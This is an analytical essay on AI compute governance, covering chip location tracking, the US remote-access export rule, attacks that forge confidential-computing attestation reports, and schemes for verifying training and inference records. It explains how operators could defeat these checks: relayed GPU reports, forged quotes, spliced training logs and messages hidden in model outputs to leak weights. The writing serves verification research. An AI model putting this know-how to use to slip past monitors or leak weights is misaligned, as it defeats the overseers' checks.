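*Tracking AI Chips* (CSET, September 2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is the most thorough policy assessment of chip-tracking methods to date. It evaluates whether each method's result is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The methods include visits by inspectors, mailing chips back for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy.

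To compare the two methods that passed, the group simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is a strong result, but it depends on assumptions about how often smugglers defeat the pings, and there is little real evidence to base those on. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, because one landmark can serve many chips, while an inspector has to travel to each site.

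CSET nevertheless recommends using both, with pings to generate leads and inspections to follow them up. This makes sense because pings can't show why a chip has stopped responding. It might have been smuggled, broken, switched off or put behind a new firewall, and someone has to go and look. An inspector can also discover that the device answering the pings is not the server the customer bought, which more pings would not reveal.

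According to the report, location verification should improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. One is its limited accuracy, and another is that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra trouble would deter. IAPS had been more optimistic about the cost in 2024, when it estimated that a software-only system would take less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

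Someone also has to keep track of where each chip is supposed to be. If that duty passes from seller to buyer with each sale, a smuggler can become responsible for reporting that a chip was smuggled. CSET therefore wants a single body, such as the government, the chip designers or trusted third parties, to track every chip's intended location. CSET also wants an independent, government-certified organisation to run the landmarks, which would remove one conflict of interest, since chip designers profit from the sales that the measurements might call into question.

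### Whether the law should require it

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to equip the most advanced chips with "chip security mechanisms", which could include regular location checks, and to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The bill was still a proposal at the end of October 2026, according to Tavenner.

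Most supporters don't claim that the checks would be impossible to defeat. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect system would give investigators an early signal, letting them act faster and raising the risk for smugglers. The chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update. IAPS compares location checks to a spam filter, which people rely on even though a skilled sender can get past it. It expects the checks to deter companies that are very afraid of being caught, and many that are willing to cheat but want to keep it secret. A government that doesn't mind being caught would at least have to pay for the deception and keep it working.

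This argument seems right for generating leads. It would not justify clearing a site because its chips answered a ping, since the smugglers with the most chips have the most to gain from building a decoy. A regulator who stopped inspecting sites that always responded on time could end up worse off than before.

The industry's objections concern both whether the technology works and what it might lead to. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that the bill is not currently viable and risks doing more harm than good. Nvidia has resisted endorsing it, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and has insisted publicly that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. A foreign customer who suspects that Washington can switch off their data centre has a good reason to buy from someone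 else, so Nvidia can lose sales even if the suspicion is false.

CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group that campaigns for the bill, replies that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause it quotes bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, but doesn't prohibit the mechanisms themselves. The concern is also plausible, since IAPS lists disabling a chip whose location nobody can verify among the things regulators might eventually do. But a signed ping by itself gives the landmark no control over the chip and doesn't expose the customer's data, and its poor accuracy gives some privacy protection. The objection applies more to what a government might add later than to the measurement.

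Some data centres have no outside network connection, often for good security reasons, and could not answer a ping. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that the bill would let companies choose between physical and software checks, and CAIS Action Fund gives periodic on-site audits as the option for isolated sites. This flexibility should make the law easier to comply with, but the amount of evidence a company must provide could vary widely depending on how strictly the government defined an acceptable check.

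### Nvidia's own tool

Nvidia already has software that does some of this. In 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a free service that lets customers monitor their GPUs. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that the service was voluntary. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly buy GPUs and rent them out. Nvidia gave no start date. It said that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company would keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

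The customer installs a small program, called the agent, on each server that contains GPUs. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent collects server information and sends it to an online portal, where the customer can see how busy the GPUs are, whether they are overheating or producing errors, and which group of machines they belong to. The agent also supports remote attestation. To locate the GPUs, the tool uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

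How far an outsider can rely on the result depends on which of those data it is based on. A delay measured by a landmark is hard to shorten, so it is hard to make a chip appear closer to the landmark than it is. If the operator typed in the location at enrolment, or software on the operator's own server reports it, the outsider has to trust the operator. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a tool that lets customers verify their products' identity and location for government audits. The customer is therefore the prover, and also runs the machine on which the agent takes its measurements.

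The 100,000 figure is less than a quarter of the number of chips that smugglers may have taken into China in two years, and until now the covered chips have belonged to customers who chose to enrol them. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent. Requiring neoclouds to install it will help only if Nvidia compares the GPUs that report in with those it sold and follows up on the missing ones. Chips that a reseller diverts before they reach any neocloud would appear in that comparison only if Nvidia knew which customer should have received them.

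Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that customers who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance, and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". But he was willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. For an honest company, a cheap way to prove location may be better than a slow licence application or general suspicion of everyone in Malaysia. IAPS similarly argued that the technology could reduce the need to restrict whole countries.

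### Renting the chip instead of smuggling it

Even if every part of this works, and a regulator knows beyond doubt that a particular GPU is in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, a company in Beijing can still rent it. The ping and the fingerprint would be the same, and an inspector would find the right server in the right rack. These location checks would all be accurate, but they wouldn't detect the activity that export controls are meant to prevent.

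The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014. US controls therefore did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in places where it could not have shipped the chips without a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. By February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) was calling the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

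The government changed this in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on the 19th, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Data centres that already served such companies had 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies based in the United States are exempt from that second requirement if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote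 access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800, and about 760 H200s reach the threshold. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but a substantial cluster for a smaller company.

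Location verification still matters under the new rule, which depends partly on which country a chip is in. But the rule also adds a claim about people and companies, and no measurement of the chip provides evidence about that claim.

### What a customer check would have to prove

The rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. A typical check would establish that a company with certain registration papers signed a contract, and that someone with that company's login used the machines. The login has the same weakness as the chip's key, because it identifies whoever holds it. Several other things must also be true before the papers and the login support the claim that no restricted company obtained more than the permitted amount of computing power.

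The papers have to show who ultimately controls the customer. A company in Singapore may belong to another in a country that doesn't publish company owners, and that company may belong to a third in China. The customer also has to be using the computing power for itself. The rule covers indirect access, so a neocloud that rents to a reseller has to find out who the reseller's customers are, and perhaps their customers as well. The customer and its owners are best placed to hide these facts, and the data centre has some incentive not to check too closely because it earns rent from the customer.

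The rule only partly addresses that incentive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies when the supplier has "knowledge" that a data centre will serve restricted customers above the threshold. This standard can reward suppliers for not asking who the customers are, which is presumably why BIS also demands thorough checks. How well the rule works will depend on what BIS accepts as thorough.

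The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. A restricted company might therefore stay below it by renting a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. Spreading chips out like this would seriously hamper training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would matter much less for running a finished model for many separate users. To detect this arrangement, BIS would have to combine records from competing companies in different countries.

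The answers can also change after the check. A neocloud may sign up a restricted customer a year after its chips arrive, or a Chinese company may buy an existing customer. In the first case, the rule requires the data centre's owner or operator to get a licence when the use changes. Here too the government mostly depends on the operator to notice and report the change.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, are exempt. To apply the exemption honestly, a data centre has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is computing. A lease or a passport can't establish the second. For example, a Chinese retailer could rent a large cluster for product recommendations and train a language model on it at night.

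Nvidia has said it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide, and it has asked Congress to give the rules a firmer basis in legislation. It also seems to be collecting more information about who rents its chips. According to a report in The Information, relayed by *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), neoclouds must now submit lists of their customers and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any GPUs. Nvidia declined to comment. These lists could be useful because Nvidia supplies many neoclouds and could notice the same customer at several of them. But each neocloud writes its own list before the chips arrive, and it may not know who is behind the names on it.

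## A valid attestation from the wrong machine

An AI company that rents chips from a neocloud wants to verify that the operator can't copy its model's weights, and the company's users want to verify that nobody at the data centre is reading their prompts. Chipmakers sell a feature for this called confidential computing, which runs the work inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and provides a signed report as evidence that it did. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical possession of a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could produce such reports for work that had no protection.

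### From the manufacturer's key to the signed quote

A typical confidential AI service pairs an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia GPUs. The processor runs a confidential virtual machine, which works like an ordinary computer with its own operating system, except that the processor encrypts the machine's memory. The server's administrators should see only scrambled data. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) traces how a TDX report gets its authority.

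A small Intel-signed program derives a device key from secrets inside each processor, and Intel issues a certificate containing the public half of that key and an identifier unique to the processor. The device key certifies a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. A verifier who trusts Intel can follow these signatures from a report back to Intel's root certificate.

The report mainly contains a measurement of the software. The processor hashes the virtual machine's initial contents, and as more software loads, it updates a register according to

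m_new = Hash(m_old, x),

where x is the hash of the new component. The operator can add to this record but can't erase anything from it, and loading the same components in a different order gives a different final value. The virtual machine can also include 64 bytes of its own data, often the verifier's nonce. The signed report is called a quote.

The quote does not cover the GPU, which runs most of the AI computation. An Nvidia GPU has its own key, firmware measurement and certificates leading back to Nvidia. Intel acknowledges that a customer therefore needs attestation from two services. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) explains that software in the virtual machine requests the GPU's report and can send it to the customer with the quote, and that the processor and GPU encrypt the connection between them.

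This encryption slows computation surprisingly little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that well-configured software ran models about 1 to 3 percent more slowly on Nvidia's B200 GPUs. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent.

The attested fact, A, is that a key certified by Intel signed this measurement and a key certified by Nvidia signed this GPU report. The customer's claim, P, is that the operator can't read or alter the work. Part of the linking assumption, L, is that both keys are still inside their chips and that those chips are the ones doing the customer's work.

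### Forged reports from fully updated machines

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory and worked out secret keys from repetitions in it. Their equipment cost under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000, and they say a hobbyist could build it from second-hand parts. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports that the attack takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives a figure of about 15 minutes.

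The Hacker News (2025) reported that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, so poor maintenance was not the cause. With a device key, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation keys and sign a quote for any software, whether or not it was running in a TEE. According to the Ritual employee's essay, one of their forged quotes contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

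WireTap, a related attack disclosed a month earlier, had done much the same to an older Intel TEE on servers with an older type of memory. It also cost under $1,000 and took less than 45 minutes. TEE.fail worked on servers with current memory and against TDX. It also worked against AMD's equivalent of TDX, where the researchers extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine.

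Some services relied on attestation quotes to keep dishonest operators out. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that the operators of its machines can't exploit customers' pending trades. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could, without being detected, read those trades and profit by trading ahead of them. They attacked separate copies of the services' systems, so no customers lost money.

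### A GPU report from another computer

In the most instructive result for AI, Chuang and colleagues ran a chat interface for a language model using dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications in TDX. The work ran without any TEE protection, but a customer who checked the service would have received a forged quote that passed verification and a valid report from an Nvidia GPU in confidential mode. The GPU report came from a different computer. The researchers did not attack a GPU, and they pointed out that they didn't need to own one.

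The GPU report was authentic, because a real Nvidia GPU had measured its firmware and signed the result. But as Goodin explains, the report doesn't identify the virtual machine the GPU is serving, so the customer couldn't tell which computer the GPU was attached to. A fresh nonce would not have helped, because the attacker could relay it.

Bryan Parno described this problem in 2008 in *Bootstrapping Trust in a Trusted Platform*. A user wants to know whether the computer in front of them is free of malware, so they ask its Trusted Platform Module (TPM) for a signed report. Malware on the computer forwards the request to a genuine TPM in a clean machine that the attacker controls, then returns that TPM's answer. The certificates show that a genuine TPM answered, but not that it was the one in the user's computer. Parno called this a cuckoo attack. Someone using an AI service over the internet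 can't even look at the computer, as Parno's user could.

Normally the processor's quote makes up for what the GPU report lacks. If the quote shows that approved software is running in the virtual machine, and that software checks the GPU it is connected to, the customer has good reason to think that the GPU and the virtual machine belong together. Nvidia presumably meant this when it told Goodin that physical controls and "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX" reduce the risk. But once attackers can forge the quote, they don't have to run the approved software, and the GPU report shows only that some genuine GPU exists somewhere.

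Putting a hash of the quote inside the GPU report would stop an attacker from reusing an old report. But an attacker who controlled both computers could still send the hash to the other computer's GPU and have it signed. The hash would show only that whoever requested the GPU report already had the quote. To conclude that the chips are in the same machine, the customer must also trust the software that made the request, or the hardware must connect the chips in a way that software can't imitate.

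Outsiders cannot easily judge how well Nvidia's hardware does this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### Why the vendors call this out of scope

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope for their TEEs, which they designed for an attacker who controls all the software on a server but can't tamper with the hardware. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change this position. For the same reason, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations.

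That is a sensible design for a large cloud, where the attacker might be a hacker who has taken over the operating system or an administrator working from another city. Neither can attach anything to a memory slot. A data-centre employee could, and Chuang and colleagues built a version of their equipment that fits in a 17-inch briefcase. But the employee would have to get it past guards and cameras, install it in a working server and avoid suspicion afterwards. The cloud company itself has little reason to try, since discovery would probably cost it far more in lost business than it could gain from one customer's data.

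Many customers seem to have expected more protection. Goodin found over a dozen organisations making confusing, misleading or false statements about what TEEs protect against. The chipmakers also promote TEEs for servers at the edge of a network, often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. Moore, who founded the security company runZero, told Goodin it was surprising that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access from the threats they cover "when it's the entire point".

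Moore's case is strong when a customer uses a TEE to avoid trusting the operator. The vendors' L includes an honest operator with a secure building, but this customer wants P to hold without one. A quote looks the same whether or not the operator is honest and the building is secure. As Phala acknowledged in its response to the attack, attestation identifies the software but not where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

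### Vouching for whoever holds the machine

Most of the remedies add evidence about who has custody of the server. They can work even though keys leak, because Intel's certificate ties each device key to a particular processor. Someone who extracts a key from a server in their basement can forge quotes, but those quotes carry that server's identifier. A verifier who accepts only processors in well-guarded places will reject them, so the attacker has to extract a key from one of the accepted machines.

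A location ping can't distinguish a guarded data centre from a warehouse next door. The simplest alternative is a list of known machines, which needs no new hardware. After WireTap, Secret Network, a blockchain service that had accepted new machines based on their quotes, suspended new entries and adopted an approved list. But users now have to trust whoever maintains the list to choose well, and to remove a machine if its owner moves or sells it. An owner could also have extracted the key before the machine went on the list.

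Proof of Cloud, an alliance formed mainly by blockchain companies, divides that trust among several witnesses. zkVerify (2025) describes the alliance's first ceremony, in which members checked five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent random challenges, verified the quotes as they arrived, and compared hashes of their results. Users must trust that the witnesses didn't collude and that the hosting companies have guarded the machines since. According to the Ritual employee's essay, this human witnessing was the only part of the scheme in operation in the first half of 2026. The alliance had also planned cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring. Witnessing every processor in a fleet of thousands would be very slow.

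Rezabek and colleagues propose Data Center Execution Assurance, which replaces the witnesses with a second chip. The cloud provider certifies the TPM in each of its servers, and the verifier asks for a TPM report as well as the TDX quote. Both contain measurements of how the virtual machine started, so the verifier can compare them. If an attacker runs the virtual machine at home and relays the TPM request to a rented cloud server, the measurements will differ unless the attacker has reproduced the start-up on both machines.

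An attacker might manage that, so the stricter version also binds keys. The TPM releases its signing key only if the server has loaded the approved host software, and the virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key into its quote. Rezabek and colleagues built this on Google servers and proved that it prevents relays under certain assumptions, including that nobody can forge the hardware's signatures. That assumption fails if an attacker already has a key from another TDX machine, because they could forge a quote containing whatever hash the check requires. So it seems wise to also check the processor's identifier.

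Phala documents a binding in the other direction for its software on Google's cloud, where the TPM report includes a hash of the TDX quote. This binding is harder to fake with a forged quote if the TPM report also shows approved software, because that software would not put a hash of someone else's quote in the report.

Google now runs a public registry where a verifier can look up a processor's identifier and find out whether the processor belongs to Google. Before the registry opened, anyone could download the start-up firmware that Google publishes for its confidential machines, run it on their own TDX server and produce a quote that looked like one from Google. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* also shows customers how to link a quote to a particular rented machine. Flashbots, a research company that works on Ethereum and employs several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers,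 has built the registry lookup into its verification software. The user has to trust Google to keep the registry accurate, guard its buildings and erase the keys from servers it retires.

Amazon and Microsoft already sign evidence that a confidential machine is running in their clouds. The guardrail system in the opening example used Amazon's version, so its users at least knew they were relying on Amazon's data centers.

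Intel wants a method that any hosting company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. The verifier checks that the identifier in the statement matches the one in the quote. This would let a small data centre in Norway vouch for its servers as Google does. Intel has released open-source tools for creating and checking the statements, but the July 2026 draft lists no implementations besides Intel's own. Flashbots would prefer this method but adopted Google's registry because it was available.

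An endorsement from Intel's scheme is weaker evidence than it may sound. It names an owner but gives no information about guards or cameras. Bronk and colleagues warn that it is only as trustworthy as its signer, and leave users to decide which signers to trust. The scheme has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default, although the draft recommends shorter periods. If a data centre sold a server after two years, the old endorsement could still pass verification for another three. A factory reset would prevent this by giving the server a new identifier, so the data centre should do one before the sale.

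All of these methods leave the memory encryption as it is. The underlying weakness is that the encryption is deterministic, so the same data stored in the same place under the same key always look the same when encrypted. Intel's early TEEs used stronger encryption that varied each time, but they protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. A server may need to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger method would slow it down considerably. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the encryption in current processors with an update. Intel told Goodin that it was still looking for an acceptable trade-off between protection and cost.

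Non-deterministic encryption is the most attractive of these remedies in principle, because it would add no new party for users to trust. But customers would have to wait for new hardware and then replace their servers. The new encryption would also remove only this weakness, and other physical attacks might still work. In the meantime, programmers can mix random values into sensitive data before storing it, so that the encrypted patterns don't repeat. They would have to do this everywhere a secret might appear, including in software they didn't write.

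### When the operator is the suspect

Some people hope to use TEEs to verify international agreements on AI. For example, a government might promise that its data centres run only approved models, and let inspectors from a rival country check the quotes. The government being checked, or a company under its authority, has the servers and can take them apart in a laboratory over several months, with a budget much larger than $1,000. Gloria Z describes extracting keys this way as "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a treaty violator.

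The remedies that work for a commercial cloud mostly fail here. An ownership endorsement signed by the suspect only identifies the suspect, whom the inspectors already knew. A registry run by the suspect's cloud company is no better. Even a commercial provider that guards its servers honestly might receive a secret order from its own government to carry out the attack, and Goodin says none of the proposed mitigations rules this out. Proposals to run safety evaluations inside TEEs have the same weakness if the developer being evaluated also has custody of the machine.

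Whoever controls Intel's or Nvidia's certificates can also certify a fake device and produce valid reports without owning a chip, and better memory encryption would not prevent this. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so China would have good reason to worry that the US government could get their help. Gloria Z thinks that relying exclusively on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable.

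The Ritual employee's essay points out that using several operators in different countries helps with some claims and hurts others. If three operators run the same calculation, a single honest one can expose a false result, but if all three hold the same secret, any of them can leak it. Adding operators is therefore only a partial answer for a treaty, which would probably need to protect both the accuracy of the results and the secrecy of each side's models.

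Researchers are working on chips with open designs and on keys that a chip regenerates from its own physical variations, which should make the keys harder to extract. These will probably take years, according to the essay. Until then, inspectors could make their own list of processors, put seals on the racks and return regularly to check them, in a more adversarial version of Proof of Cloud's ceremony. They would rely mainly on the seals and visits to know that the quotes came from the right machines. They could still use the TEE to check what software was running without seeing the models or the users' data.

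## Records of what a data centre computed

A treaty or regulator might require anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set amount of computation to report it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to enforce such rules, calls this amount a compute threshold and treats all computing power above it as something to verify. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶ operations. The claim, P, would be that no unreported training run above the threshold took place at a particular data centre.

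The easiest evidence to obtain is the operator's own log. The operator could publish a hash of each day's entries so that later changes could be detected. But the attested fact, A, would only be that the operator had written the entries by the time the hash was published. The linking assumption, L, is that the entries are true and complete, and the operator controls both. The operator could log a forbidden training run as ordinary customer work or leave it out of the log.

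A verifier can expose a false entry by recomputing the work it describes, but missing entries have proved a much harder problem because they leave nothing to recompute.

### Rerunning parts of a training run

Training software repeatedly runs a model on a batch of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way for trainers to prove that they had done this work. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, along with the data and settings used in between. A verifier picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training from the earlier one in each pair, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. This takes far less computation than repeating the whole run.

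In later papers, researchers produced records that passed verification although the claimed training had not happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of this field, lists several ways to forge such records, including synthetic data, data in a chosen order, and chosen starting weights. A forger can decide on the checkpoints first and then construct data that seem to lead from each to the next.

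Proof-of-learning tested whether the sampled steps were reproducible. Baker and colleagues call this faithfulness, and say the verifier also needs uniqueness, meaning that nobody could in practice produce such a record except by doing the declared training. Reproducible steps don't guarantee uniqueness, because a forger can splice together pieces of different training runs so that every step is genuine except at the joins. If a record has 1,000 segments and one contains a false join, a verifier who reruns 50 segments at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it.

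In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger version called proof-of-training-data, which aims to verify what data a model was trained on. The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a source of randomness that the verifier can check, which prevents any forgery that depends on choosing them. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models tend to, and looks for abrupt jumps in the weights. These tests take little enough computation to run on every segment, so they can catch joins that random reruns would miss.

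The defences have had only limited experimental testing, and they are poorly suited to some kinds of training. In many forms of reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can shuffle the data in advance. A forger could also submit a "training" program that copies finished weights the forger has hidden in the data, and a rerun would reproduce the result perfectly.

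Baker and colleagues suggest restricting the form of the program to prevent this. Each update would have to fit

W_next = W_now + u(g₁, …, g_now),

where W stands for the weights, each g is a gradient (the direction of change that would reduce the model's error on a batch of data), and u is a short, simple function. The verifier could calculate the gradients with their own code. Baker and colleagues compile many such constraints but say it is unclear which would be enough to rule out forgery. And all of them apply to models that the trainer has chosen to declare. A trainer with a secret model would just not submit a record.

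### Taps, hashes and a sealed room

One way to reduce this dependence on the operator is to record the data going in and out of the machines. The most complete design for this is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The draft assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival states with excellent hackers, and that neither trusts the other's chips.

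1. Inspectors divide the data centre into pods of up to a few hundred AI chips. Each pod's only permitted link to the outside passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the hashes, but not the traffic, to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes and recomputes them from its own copy, to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.
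3. The operator keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest stating which hashes belong to which job.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
5. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a machine they trust in this sealed environment. All three check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the job and look for violations. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree.

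The hashes are commitments, so the operator can't rewrite the traffic after learning which part the verifier wants to see. If the operator doesn't supply traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different result, the manifest may be false or something may have broken, and the operator and verifier need to investigate.

The only parts of this design that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, whereas remote attestation depends on a key inside a chip. A fibre splitter, for example, can be two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. The trusted machines would be too slow to rerun large models, so they would delegate the work to ordinary AI chips. They would give those chips the inputs but not the claimed outputs, so that a compromised chip could not return the answer the operator wanted.

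Here A is that certain traffic crossed the link and that the declared job reproduces it. L includes the assumption that nothing important happened without leaving traces in that traffic. Pods of this size are meant for inference (running a finished model). A training run spread over many pods would have to send a lot of data between them, so monitoring it would require either a single perimeter around the whole cluster or taps on much faster internal connections.

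An operator could also send results out by another route, such as radio signals or the power line. Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to hold these leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a 100-gigabyte model would take about 25 years, but the same channel could carry around 125 characters of text per second, which is faster than most people read. The limit would therefore be effective against smuggling out a secretly trained model but would do little to stop someone from secretly using one. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a drive.

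Nobody has yet built the whole system. Some parts are ordinary technology. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse has used 60 devices to tap and timestamp its trading traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of network packets, but it used a reprogrammable switch. Cankaya wants a version with its logic fixed in hardware, and no such version exists.

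### When an honest rerun gives a different answer

Recomputation is simplest if the same job always gives the same result. AI models often don't, because computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which word a model chooses next, and after that the original and recomputed texts may have little in common.

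Cankaya argues that the operator can make exact replay possible with little overhead. Operators would have to avoid calculations whose order depends on which processor finishes first, and record the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how they divided the model among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Of these, only the batch size, a single whole number, changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, software on a different kind of computer can imitate the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but the program was not built for speed, and replaying a leading model this way could be very slow.

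A verifier can instead accept results that are close enough. TOPLOC keeps a compact record of some of the largest values inside the model as it generates text, and the verifier checks whether a rerun gives nearly the same values. DiFR reruns the model with the same random seed, which fixes the choices that would otherwise be random, and measures how far the recorded words depart from those the rerun would produce. Because the text already exists, the verifier's model can process it all at once, which is much faster than generating it again.

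To set the tolerance for such a method, designers need to know how much honest results vary across the permitted hardware and software. If the tolerance is too low, honest operators will fail the check, and if it is too high, an operator could substitute a version of the model that needs less computation, such as one with less precise weights. According to Cankaya, DiFR can verify the weights' precision and any other property that affects the numbers at least as much. A change with a smaller effect might pass.

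Tolerances also let an operator hide messages in a model's outputs. If several slightly different outputs would all pass, the operator can encode a secret by choosing among them, and could smuggle out the model's weights a few bits at a time inside ordinary replies. Statistical work has greatly reduced the estimate of how much could leak this way. Exact replay would remove that choice by allowing only one valid output.

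### How much random checks can find

Suppose that a fraction f of the records are false and that a rerun always exposes a false one. If the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If 0.1 percent of records are false and the verifier checks 3,000, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. With 300 checks it is 26 percent, and with 10,000 it is 99.995 percent. The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 3,000 checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a million. The assumption that a rerun always exposes a false record matters more. If reruns exposed only half of the false records checked, perhaps because the tolerance was too generous, the chance with 3,000 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

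Sampling makes even very compute-intensive checks practical. Cankaya considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which would also keep the traffic private. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a medium-sized model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). A company with 200,000 GPUs, answering 17 billion requests a day, could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs daily. If all the proofs passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules.

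That is impressive for 0.05 percent of the company's GPUs, but 0.028 percent of 17 billion requests a day is still nearly 5 million. Random checks are good at detecting violations that make up a large share of the work, but someone who needed only a few forbidden answers would almost certainly get them.

Work left out of the committed record is a more basic problem. In the formula, f is the fraction of recorded work that is false, so a hidden training run does not increase f. If every record is true, f is zero and the chance of detection is 1 − 1ᵏ = 0, however many records the verifier checks.

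### Accounting for all the chip time

Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem. Their main answer is compute accounting, in which the verifier estimates how much computation the chips could have done and checks that the declared jobs use up nearly all of it. A simple version counts chip-hours:

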